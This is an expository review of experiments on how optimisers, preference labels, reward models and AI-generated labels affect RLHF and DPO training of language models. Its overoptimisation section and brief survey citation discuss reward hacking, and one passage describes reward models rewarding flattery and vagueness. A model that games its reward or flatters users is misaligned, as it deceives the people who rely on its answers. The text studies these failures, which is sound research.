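Other experiments found much bigger differences between DPO and PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on general instructions and then trained it on SafeRLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and safety. The SFT model gave safe answers 41.6% of the time. DPO raised this to 55.4% and PPO to 99.5%.

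Most of PPO's 44-point lead over DPO depended on the starting model and the choice of preference pairs. Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from SafeRLHF, which raised DPO's safety rate to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and removing those in which both were safe raised it to 95.8% but made the answers less helpful. Several rounds of DPO on fresh answers, labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.9%. The resulting policy was still less helpful than the PPO one.

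Xu and colleagues also use a small example to show how DPO can go wrong. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C. The only label says that A is better than B. If the policy gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

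The loss falls to zero when $b$ does, whether $a$ is 1 or 0.1. A policy that writes C 90% of the time can therefore have zero loss, although nobody has compared C with anything. PPO applies its KL penalty to the answers the policy writes, so it would rule out C. The example is extreme, since a language model normally gives every answer some probability, but it shows how little the DPO loss controls answers outside the dataset.

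PPO can also fail badly with the wrong settings. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter coding model on APPS, a set of programming problems, using test cases to decide the reward. They measured how often at least one of five attempts solved an introductory problem:

| Training | Solved |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 18.0% |
| With normalised advantages | 38.1% |
| With larger batches as well | 42.3% |
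| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 44.4% |

An advantage is the amount by which an answer's reward exceeds the reward PPO predicted. Normalising advantages puts them on a common scale. These changes left the test cases the same but turned a large loss into a gain. Someone who tried only basic PPO might have blamed the reward for the loss.

The same changes made much less difference on HH-RLHF, where they raised PPO's average score from 0.706 to 0.718, as measured by a separate reward model. The SFT model scored 0.532 and DPO 0.611. When GPT-4 compared answers from the PPO and DPO policies, it preferred PPO's 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, and the rest were ties. Ivison and colleagues had found a difference of only 0.1 points on HH-RLHF, but they used a different starting model and mostly different kinds of test. The measured gap between PPO and DPO therefore varies even when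 the human comparisons are the same.

### Seventeen algorithms on human preferences

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) compared many more optimisers, training Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma models with 17 algorithms on human preferences about Reddit summaries and on HH-RLHF. Each algorithm had the same computing budget and a search over three values for each of three settings. The study included more than 3,500 training runs. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared the trained models' answers to 200 prompts with the SFT model's answers.

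On HH-RLHF, the win rates ranged from 42% to 69%. Five algorithms finished below 50%, which means the judge rated the policy worse after training on the human preferences than the SFT model. Good labels are therefore not enough by themselves. But the best algorithms were close together. DPO and REINFORCE (an older and simpler relative of PPO) with a baseline reached 69%, GRPO 68%, plain REINFORCE 67% and a rejection-sampling method 66%. With 200 prompts, the standard error on each figure is more than three points, so the order among the best algorithms means very little.

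PPO reached 59%, ten points behind DPO. Spangher and colleagues ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, so it had the fresh answers that ordinary DPO lacks. Its success fits Tang and colleagues' finding, and the online training helps explain why the result looks like the opposite of what Ivison and Xu found. Spangher and colleagues' search also didn't vary PPO's batch size, which had mattered a lot on APPS. The result is better evidence that fresh answers and simple methods work well than that ordinary DPO beats well-tuned PPO.

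The researchers estimated that the judge was only 70% accurate. If its mistakes were random, they would pull every win rate towards 50%, and the true differences between algorithms would be larger than those measured. If it was biased towards an irrelevant feature, such as length, it could have favoured particular algorithms. Win rates also varied between tasks. IPO matched DPO at 69% on summaries but reached only 51% on HH-RLHF.

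### Do rankings survive a change of model size?

A ranking of optimisers at 2 billion parameters may not hold for larger models. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, tested this with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models, all using the same software. The runs covered eight algorithms and four model sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, but not every algorithm at every size. Li also compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each.

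None of the other 19 versions was significantly better than the original, but the test was too weak to show that inventing new DPO losses is mostly a waste of time. A version called ORPO beat the original by 4.1 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.013. It missed significance only because Li divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the 19 comparisons, which gave 0.0026. The runs were also not really independent repeats for 12 of the 20 versions, which ended with identical training losses in all five runs. Li attributes this to a software bug that kept the data in the same order.

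*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports preliminary tests on generating Amazon reviews, using text that people wrote. Four alternatives to DPO did not consistently beat it, and some did noticeably worse. The tests scored the output largely by its word overlap with real reviews, which is a poor measure of what people prefer.

Li's most striking result was that the rankings reversed at 7 billion parameters. SimPO, a version of DPO that has no reference model and averages log probabilities over an answer's length, went from worst to best on GSM8K. SFT went from best to worst among the five methods that Li tested at both sizes:

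| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

KTO learns from individual answers marked good or bad, without pairing them. "Strict" scoring accepts an answer only in the required format, while "flexible" scoring looks for the right number anywhere in it. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first of five with strict scoring but fourth with flexible scoring, so its rise to first place was mostly due to formatting. SFT declines and DPO rises under both kinds of scoring, so there is still some evidence that the ranking depends on model size.

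Formatting distorts the results for the 3-billion-parameter model even more. Before training, that model scored 10.7% with strict scoring and 62.9% with flexible scoring. SFT and DPO raised the strict score but cut the flexible score to 44.3% and 42.9% respectively. The strict score rose because formatting improved, even though the trained models gave far fewer correct answers.

SimPO's poor results on small models may also have something to do with its settings. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ and a target margin of $\gamma = 0.5$ in the loss

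$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. To reach the margin, the average log probability per token has to be $0.5/0.1 = 5$ higher in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. That makes its typical token about 148 times as probable. Training will keep pushing towards this nearly impossible target, with no reference model to hold the policy back. DPO had the same $\beta$, but it adds up log probabilities over the whole answer and has no margin, so the setting means something quite different there. Sharing settings makes an experiment tidy without necessarily making it fair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most developers, and Li's results are not strong enough to refute that.

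### Li's hierarchy of leverage

Li combines the results into a "hierarchy of leverage", which estimates how much each design decision can change accuracy. Model size comes first at about 50 percentage points, followed by the choice between SFT and preference training at about 10, online or offline training at about 9, and the loss function at about 1. It's an appealing guide for a developer with a limited budget. Each figure has problems, though:

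- The figure for size mostly reflects the models Li started with. Before any of Li's training, accuracy was already 19.6% at 0.5 billion parameters and 75.8% at 7 billion.
- SFT and preference training used different data. SFT imitated reference solutions, while DPO and its relatives learned from pairs that the models had generated themselves.
- The online advantage is the 8.9-point gap between DPO and SGRPO, a form of GRPO, at 1.5 billion parameters. SGRPO learned from rewards for fresh answers and had no KL penalty, so more than the timing changed. At 0.5 billion parameters it was slightly worse than DPO, and Li did not run it at the two larger sizes.
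- The loss function can matter by far more than one point. The 20 versions of DPO covered a range of 15.7 points, mostly because some did badly. At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 58.0%, while a version that applied its loss to whole answers instead of individual tokens scored 39.6%, though at an earlier checkpoint.

Li's comparisons used training pairs drawn from the models' own attempts at 7,473 school maths problems, not human preferences. Right and wrong answers to such problems are easy to separate, while people often disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better. An optimiser may work well with clean labels and worse with noisy ones, or the reverse.

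The choice of algorithm also made almost no difference outside school maths. At 1.5 billion parameters, scores spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 on three general reasoning benchmarks. Li concludes that the algorithm is irrelevant there. However, training changed no model's score on those benchmarks by more than 0.3 points, which left little room for the optimisers to differ.

### Changing the data and keeping DPO

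Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, reversed the design. They kept DPO and its settings fixed, and trained eight SFT models on each of five public preference datasets. Their main results are averages over 14 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 50.1 | 56.6 | 46.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 | 50.9 |
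| ORPO dataset | 52.1 | 58.5 | 45.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 | 49.6 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 | 46.5 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 | 45.9 |

The ORPO dataset is separate from the algorithm of the same name. TuluDPO was the best of the five datasets for all eight models, which had from 1 to 8 billion parameters, although the ranking of the other four varied between models. The difference between the best and worst datasets was 3.8 points for Llama, 2.5 for Qwen and 5.2 for SmolLM3. Ivison and colleagues had trained TÜLU 2 with DPO on 14 datasets and found a wider range, from 51.5 to 61.0, partly because Chatbot Arena data did so much damage to safety.

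Djuhera and colleagues then built a better dataset from the same five sources. A language model rated the prompts, and a reward model checked whether the preferred answer in each pair scored higher. In every dataset but the coding one, the scores matched the labels for only 70% to 80% of pairs. The researchers kept the matching pairs, favoured highly rated prompts, and adjusted the mixture of tasks. The new dataset was 30% smaller than TuluDPO but raised Llama's average from 54.0 to 56.0 and Qwen's from 59.6 to 62.1. These gains are larger than PPO's average advantage over DPO in Ivison and colleagues' experiments, though the models and benchmarks differ.

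The preference datasets differed in their prompts and answers as well as their labels, so these results don't establish that labels matter more than optimisers. Training Llama on Code-Preference-Pairs raised its score on HumanEval, a coding test, from 57.9% to 70.7%, while its score on the ARC-Challenge science questions fell from 55.0% to 45.1%. An obvious explanation is that the prompts were about code. The datasets also differed in size, and even the improved mixture changed which prompts and answers the model saw.

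Ivison and colleagues came closer to changing only the labels when they trained with DPO on two versions of UltraFeedback, which gives each answer an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Both versions used the same prompts and pool of answers. Choosing preferred answers by the overall score gave an average of 60.3, while choosing them by the mean of the separate scores gave 61.0. This 0.7-point difference came from changing how the researchers turned existing ratings into labels, and it is the same size as PPO's average advantage over DPO.

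### What a small optimiser gap implies about labels

If two optimisers produce equally good policies from the same human comparisons, both policies may have learned the same thing from the labellers' choices, and the labels could then account for most of the success. The policies may instead have learned to write longer, better-formatted answers, which they might have learned from almost any labels. The 0.1-point gap between DPO and PPO on HH-RLHF is compatible with either explanation.

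A large gap is just as ambiguous. In the earlier invented example, the strong optimiser added 11 points with human labels and 3 with shuffled ones. An experimenter who used only the human labels couldn't tell how much of the 11-point gain depended on them.

Optimiser comparisons therefore measure how much one training method improves on another when the labels are already informative. To measure what the labels add, an experimenter has to keep the prompts, answers and optimiser the same and change only how the winner of each pair is chosen.

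## Experiments that change the reward model and keep the preference data

Reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour different values even when trained on the same preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of reward models that differed only in the language model they started from. Each reward model then scored one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Compared with the Gemma versions, the Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher and words about relationships lower.

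This can happen because the labels constrain only the score differences within labelled pairs. Two reward models can fit every pair equally well and still differ in how they score answers that nobody compared. During PPO, the policy mostly generates such answers.

### Freedom and love

The scoring method, called exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier study by Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Most prompts have far too many possible answers to score them all, but there are only as many one-token answers as tokens in the model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. The researchers scored each token as an answer to the "greatest thing" prompt and sorted the results.

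One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data. The Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", followed closely by "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based one scored "Freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery". The starting model did not cause every oddity. Both reward models gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, probably because such words often appear in the rejected answers in preference data.

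The 2025 study compared the token rankings of ten leading public reward models. The base model, taken alone, explained about 27% of the variance in how much the rankings differed. That figure may include effects of model size and developer, which reward models with the same base often share. When the researchers added each model's position on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the base model's effect became only marginally significant. A stepwise regression kept both factors, with coefficients of 0.69 for RewardBench position and 0.05 for the base model.

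For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues took "agency" words, such as "success" and "freedom", and "communion" words, such as "love" and "friends", from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half about the best thing and half about the worst. On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 on Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Conventionally, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

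The difference was clearer at the top of the rankings. For Gemma-based reward models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based ones, they included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. However, all these figures describe the ten public reward models, which differed in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, and none of the six Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

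### The difference exists before preference training

If reward models inherit these leanings, the language models they start from should have them too. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary and found the same split between agency and communion in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained models.

They also turned the two language models into a reward model. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which DPO uses to express a reward through a policy, works for any pair of models. If Gemma is the reference model and Llama is the result, the reward that would turn one into the other is

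$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. In practice the raw ratio picks out junk. A token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ under Llama and $10^{-20}$ under Gemma gets a log ratio of about 18, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models. To check this measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure put all ten at the top when the prompt format matched the one used in training.

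On the "greatest thing" prompt, the reward that would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B was highest for "Freedom", lowest for a piece of Markdown formatting, and second lowest for "Love". The researchers repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size.

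### How much preference data removes it

In the controlled experiment, Christian and colleagues built reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained one pair on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection and others on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. Both collections pool earlier datasets, some labelled by people and some by models.

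In the Skywork runs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest early on, narrowed for about the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Using more data helped, but its source made little difference. Closing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons, more than the 65,000 that Stiennon and colleagues collected for their summarisation work.

In an exploratory test with Qwen 2.5 3B, which leans even more towards communion than Gemma does, the gap from the other two models was still there after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also differed strikingly, but their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text. That method may also have preserved the base model's leanings.

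These thresholds may not hold for other training methods or questions. The researchers trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adjusts a small set of added ones, so training all the weights might close the gap with less data. Preference datasets also contain few questions like "What is the greatest thing ever?", and the starting model probably matters less on questions that labellers saw often. Finally, the researchers did not train policies with these reward models, so it is unclear how much of the difference would carry over to a finished chatbot.

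### A larger reward model with the same labels

Starting models also differ in capability. Ivison and colleagues trained reward models with 13 and 70 billion parameters on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, then used each to train the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2 policy with PPO. They also tested each reward model with best-of-16 selection on the SFT model's answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
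|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 70B | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |

The larger reward model was much better at recognising good answers, and it nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16. The average after PPO rose by only 0.6 points, mostly because of higher scores on school maths. The two gains were measured on different sets of benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is large. With a policy based on Llama 3 8B, replacing an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the 70-billion-parameter one raised the average from 64.9 to 65.8.

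In other runs, Ivison and colleagues also changed the preference data, training reward models on a larger mixture of datasets. The 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on this mixture had the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, but the policy trained with it averaged only 61.6. Unlike the two runs in the table, these runs can't separate the effect of the reward model from that of its data. However, the labels for the two runs in the table came from GPT-4 rather than people.

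The labels alone did not provide the five extra points on GSM8K. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found more evidence that skill at judging maths comes from the starting model. In most of their benchmark, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They trained reward models from several starting models on the same combination of two preference datasets, and reported the best run for each. The one based on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct chose correctly on 71.6% of maths problems, compared with 61.7% for one based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 69.9% for one based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On safety, the small Llama model did better than the small Qwen model, with 89.6% against 79.8%.

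The benefit of a larger reward model also depends on the rest of the pipeline. Ivison and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter reward model worked well with a weaker KL penalty, whereas the smaller one was more sensitive to the penalty's strength. Prompts from GSM8K helped with the larger reward model, but with the smaller one they gave worse maths results than prompts from UltraFeedback, perhaps because the smaller model couldn't judge answers to unfamiliar questions.

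### Better scores, worse policies

Researchers had hoped to choose reward models by benchmark, since training a policy with each candidate is expensive. An early test of this approach with human judges was discouraging. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had nine popular reward models score the same 16 answers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. They turned each reward model's scores into preference pairs, used those to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO, and entered the nine copies anonymously in Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

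The best copy scored 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap that corresponds to winning about 56% of direct comparisons. The untrained Llama model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no visible improvement. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, came last. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Accuracy at predicting other Chatbot Arena votes predicted them better, though nine models are too few to establish a rule. The results show that the choice of reward model matters, but they don't show why, because the reward models came from several developers and had different training data.

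Malik and colleagues found that, across 113 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection. They also used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1 8B, which averaged 54.1 beforehand. Benchmark scores did not predict the PPO results for nine reward models that came from the same line of Tulu models and had learned from prompts like those used in PPO. Those nine scored from about 50 to 69 on the benchmark, yet all of them raised the policy's average to between 59.5 and 60.7. The highest average came from the reward model with the second-lowest benchmark score.

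The same policy performed much worse when trained with reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows six reward models trained for one epoch at the same learning rate. Rows with the same description are separate runs.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 59.1 | 53.0 | 60.3 |
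| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 71.9 | 55.7 | 55.8 |

With both datasets, training the reward model from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu on identical labels raised its benchmark score by four or five points and lowered the PPO result by about the same amount. The gap remained with a weaker KL penalty.

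Tulu and Llama Instruct descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ in what developers did afterwards, so this is not a clash between model families. Malik and colleagues used only reward models that shared the policy's tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, so they did not test PPO with a reward model from a different family.

The Llama-based reward models were the best of the six at choosing among the starting policy's answers, but problems appeared when they were used in PPO training. One possible cause is low reward variance, which can slow PPO even when the reward model ranks answers correctly. Another is that PPO moves the policy towards new answers, which the reward model may score less accurately. Malik and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

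They did find that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and ranked them with reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen. Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from a closely related model, higher than the other groups did. The preference data also mattered, as reward models trained on Tulu data ranked Tulu's answers higher. But the bias towards the base model remained when they compared only reward models trained on the same data.

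### Overoptimisation

Optimising a policy against a reward model can improve the policy at first and then make it worse, as Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge so many policies would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. They used it to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then usually fell.

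For best-of-N selection, the gain in gold score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

The distance $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the starting policy's usual ones. For best-of-N, the divergence is about $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or 1.8 when $N$ is 16. The curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, where the gain is $a^2/4b$, and further optimisation makes the answers worse. Both $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Larger proxies reached higher peaks with the same labels, so how much a set of labels can improve the answers depends on the model that learns from them.

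The 2022 experiments gave no equally neat rule for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all possible answers suits a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the expected gain in quality satisfies

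$$\Delta \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The part with $K$ holds because a policy that stays close to its starting point can't improve much. The part with $M$ holds because a set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy can do no better than pick the best of them, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. This bound grows very slowly, since increasing $M$ from a thousand to a million multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4.

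Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then measured the best gain each could produce through best-of-N selection or an idealised form of KL-penalised training. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained at least 97% of the variation when the labels were clean. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well, so the diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The researchers did not use human labels or train a policy.

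The theory also leaves out what a reward model has learned in pretraining. It assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of any other, so an answer that nobody compared is expected to be of average quality. But a reward model based on a capable language model may recognise a correct proof even if no labeller compared one like it. The formula's limit on what $M$ labels can teach therefore applies only to a learner that starts with no information about which answers are good.

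*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that overoptimisation affects DPO and similar methods, which don't train a separate reward model, as well as PPO. It sometimes begins before training has gone through the data once. Where it begins also depends on the test. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO for longer, scores on the model-judged AlpacaEval kept improving while scores on GSM8K and on an instruction-following test fell.

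A reward model can also exaggerate a slight bias in the labels. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied four reward models trained on Skywork data. They edited answers to add features such as flattery or vagueness, then compared the reward models' choices with people's. These features were unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected answers in the training data, and the results suggest that the reward models learned to rely on them more than people do. In such cases, the reward model determines how strongly the policy learns a bias already present in the labels.

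### People wrote the pretraining text too

The same preference data can produce different objectives depending on the model that learns from it. Part of what PPO maximises therefore comes from the starting model, and some of that comes from pretraining, as the agency and communion results show. One reply is that people still deserve the credit, because they wrote the pretraining text. On this view, if a reward model based on Llama scores "Freedom" highly, it learned to do so from human writing.

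That is a fair reply to the claim that models get their values from nowhere, but it doesn't support the usual claim for RLHF, which is that people made the model better by judging its answers. The writers of web pages and books weren't judging a model's answers, and most had no idea that a model would learn from their work. Llama and Gemma both learned from enormous amounts of human writing yet came out with different leanings, so the difference must lie in which texts their developers chose and how they trained on them. Those are human decisions, but there is no sign that anyone made them in order to rank freedom above love.

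Counting pretraining text as human input also does not raise the share of a gain due to the labels. If a lab replaces human labels with shuffled ones and keeps the same starting model, the pretraining text contributes to both results, so its contribution cancels out of the comparison.

Labellers may deserve some of the credit for what reward models inherit from their starting models. Malik and colleagues built reward models on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through Meta's own preference training. On the same combined data, those reward models scored 72.8 on RewardBench 2, against 64.9 for ones built on the purely pretrained version. Some of that advantage may come from comparisons that Meta's labellers made. An experiment that holds the new preference data fixed would attribute the labellers' earlier work to the starting model.

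## Experiments that replace human labels with labels from a model

Researchers can test whether people have to choose the preferred answers by training two policies on the same pairs, one with human labels and one with a language model's, then asking people to compare their outputs. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google did this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024). Anthropic had already used AI labels in 2022, when it introduced Constitutional AI, in which a language model picks between answers by following written principles. But it trained its reward model on a mixture of human and AI choices, and did not compare the two sources directly.

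Lee and colleagues used comparisons of Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues, and the helpful and harmless halves of HH-RLHF. Each pair already had a human label, and they used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to add another. They started all the policies and reward models from versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model, and trained every policy with REINFORCE.

The labeller received instructions and both answers, wrote out its reasoning, and then had to reply "1" or "2". The researchers recorded the probability of each reply, so a label could be 60% for one answer and 40% for the other. They asked twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and averaged the results. This helped because the labeller sometimes chose by position, picking the same position both times in 18% of test pairs.

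Human judges then ranked the policies' answers. The adjusted figures estimate what the win rates would have been if the answers had been equally long:

| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

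Before the length adjustment, no difference between AI and human labels was statistically significant. On summaries, length mattered more than the label source and accounted for more than half of each policy's lead over SFT. Equal results can also mean that neither set of labels helped. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither policy was meaningfully better than SFT after the length adjustment.

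For harmless dialogue, judges rated each answer separately and found 64% of the SFT model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 88% for the model trained on PaLM 2's labels. The human labels came from Anthropic's annotators, who had picked the safer of two answers, while Google's judges decided whether a single answer was harmful. PaLM 2's labels may have led to a higher score because they were closer to the judges' standard or more consistent, so the result doesn't establish that PaLM 2 identifies harm better than people do.

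The experiment changed more than the source of the labels. The AI labels were probabilities, while the human labels were plain choices. On summaries, the two reward models started from different checkpoints, because each worked better from a different one. The researchers also used a language model to help decide when to stop training each policy, including the one trained on human labels. The model compared several of the policy's checkpoints with the SFT model, and the researchers then looked at a dozen examples themselves.

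### A weak labeller is nearly as good

The reward models trained on human labels predicted new human choices better than those trained on AI labels. On helpfulness, they were right 76.0% of the time, against 67.8%. This eight-point advantage in accuracy raised the win rate by one point. Some of the accuracy advantage probably came from learning the original labellers' own habits, which Google's judges didn't share.

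Lee and colleagues also labeled summaries with PaLM 2 Extra-Small, so that the labeler was no larger than the policy. It agreed with the human labels only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large, and in 56% of pairs it chose the same position even after the two summaries were swapped. Yet judges preferred the resulting policy to SFT 68% of the time. After the length adjustment, the figure was 59%, the same as with the large labeler. Much of the gain on summaries therefore needed only a crude signal, though it is hard to say how crude without a policy trained on random labels for comparison.

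How the researchers used the labeller made a bigger difference than whether the labels came from humans or AI. In a variant called direct RLAIF, they dropped the reward model and had the labeller score every new answer from 1 to 10 during training. With PaLM 2 Extra-Small as the labeller, the win rate on summaries rose from 68% to 74%, three times the two-point difference between human and AI labels. On helpful dialogue, direct RLAIF beat SFT 66% of the time, although the labeller and the starting policy were the same model. This training used no stronger model and no new human choices, so the model must already have been able to recognise better answers than it usually wrote.

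Labels from PaLM 2 Large produced a better policy when the model had detailed instructions and wrote out its reasoning (a 67% win rate over SFT) than when it was just asked which summary was better (63%). The detailed prompt had produced a 71% win rate in the main comparison, so these figures can move by four points between rounds of judging.

Combining human and AI labels didn't help. A reward model trained on both gave a win rate of 71%, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. An AI label cost an estimated 6 cents, compared with 67 cents for a human label.

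### Why not copy the labeller?

A model that can judge answers can usually write them too. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked which skill is more useful for training. They separated three roles: a teacher that writes example answers for SFT, a critic that labels the preference pairs, and an evaluator that judges the finished policy. Developers of open models had often used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic.

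The researchers took prompts from ShareGPT, a public dataset with answers from GPT-3.5. For RLAIF, they fine-tuned a model on the teacher's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers to the rest, labeled by the critic. Each pair contained one answer from the teacher and one from the fine-tuned model. For plain SFT, they fine-tuned a model on the teacher's answers to all the prompts. They then measured how often each trained model beat an older OpenAI model on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval.

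When the researchers first trained models on GPT-3.5's answers, further training on GPT-4's feedback usually raised the win rate by more than ten points. But training on GPT-4's answers alone, with no feedback, worked as well or better for every starting model they tried. Adding GPT-4's feedback to these models brought little or no improvement. The researchers found the same pattern with Claude in place of GPT-4. Much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback therefore came from using a model stronger than GPT-3.5, and training on the stronger model's answers is a simpler way to get that benefit.

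The critic and the evaluator were always the same model with the same prompt, which confounds the comparison. Sharma and colleagues did this on purpose to give RLAIF the best chance, since the policy was trained on GPT-4's preferences and then judged by them. That makes RLAIF's failure to win more striking. But GPT-4 was also the teacher of the SFT models it judged, so if it rates answers that resemble its own more highly, imitation had an advantage too. The results show which training method GPT-4 or Claude rated higher, and people might have chosen differently.

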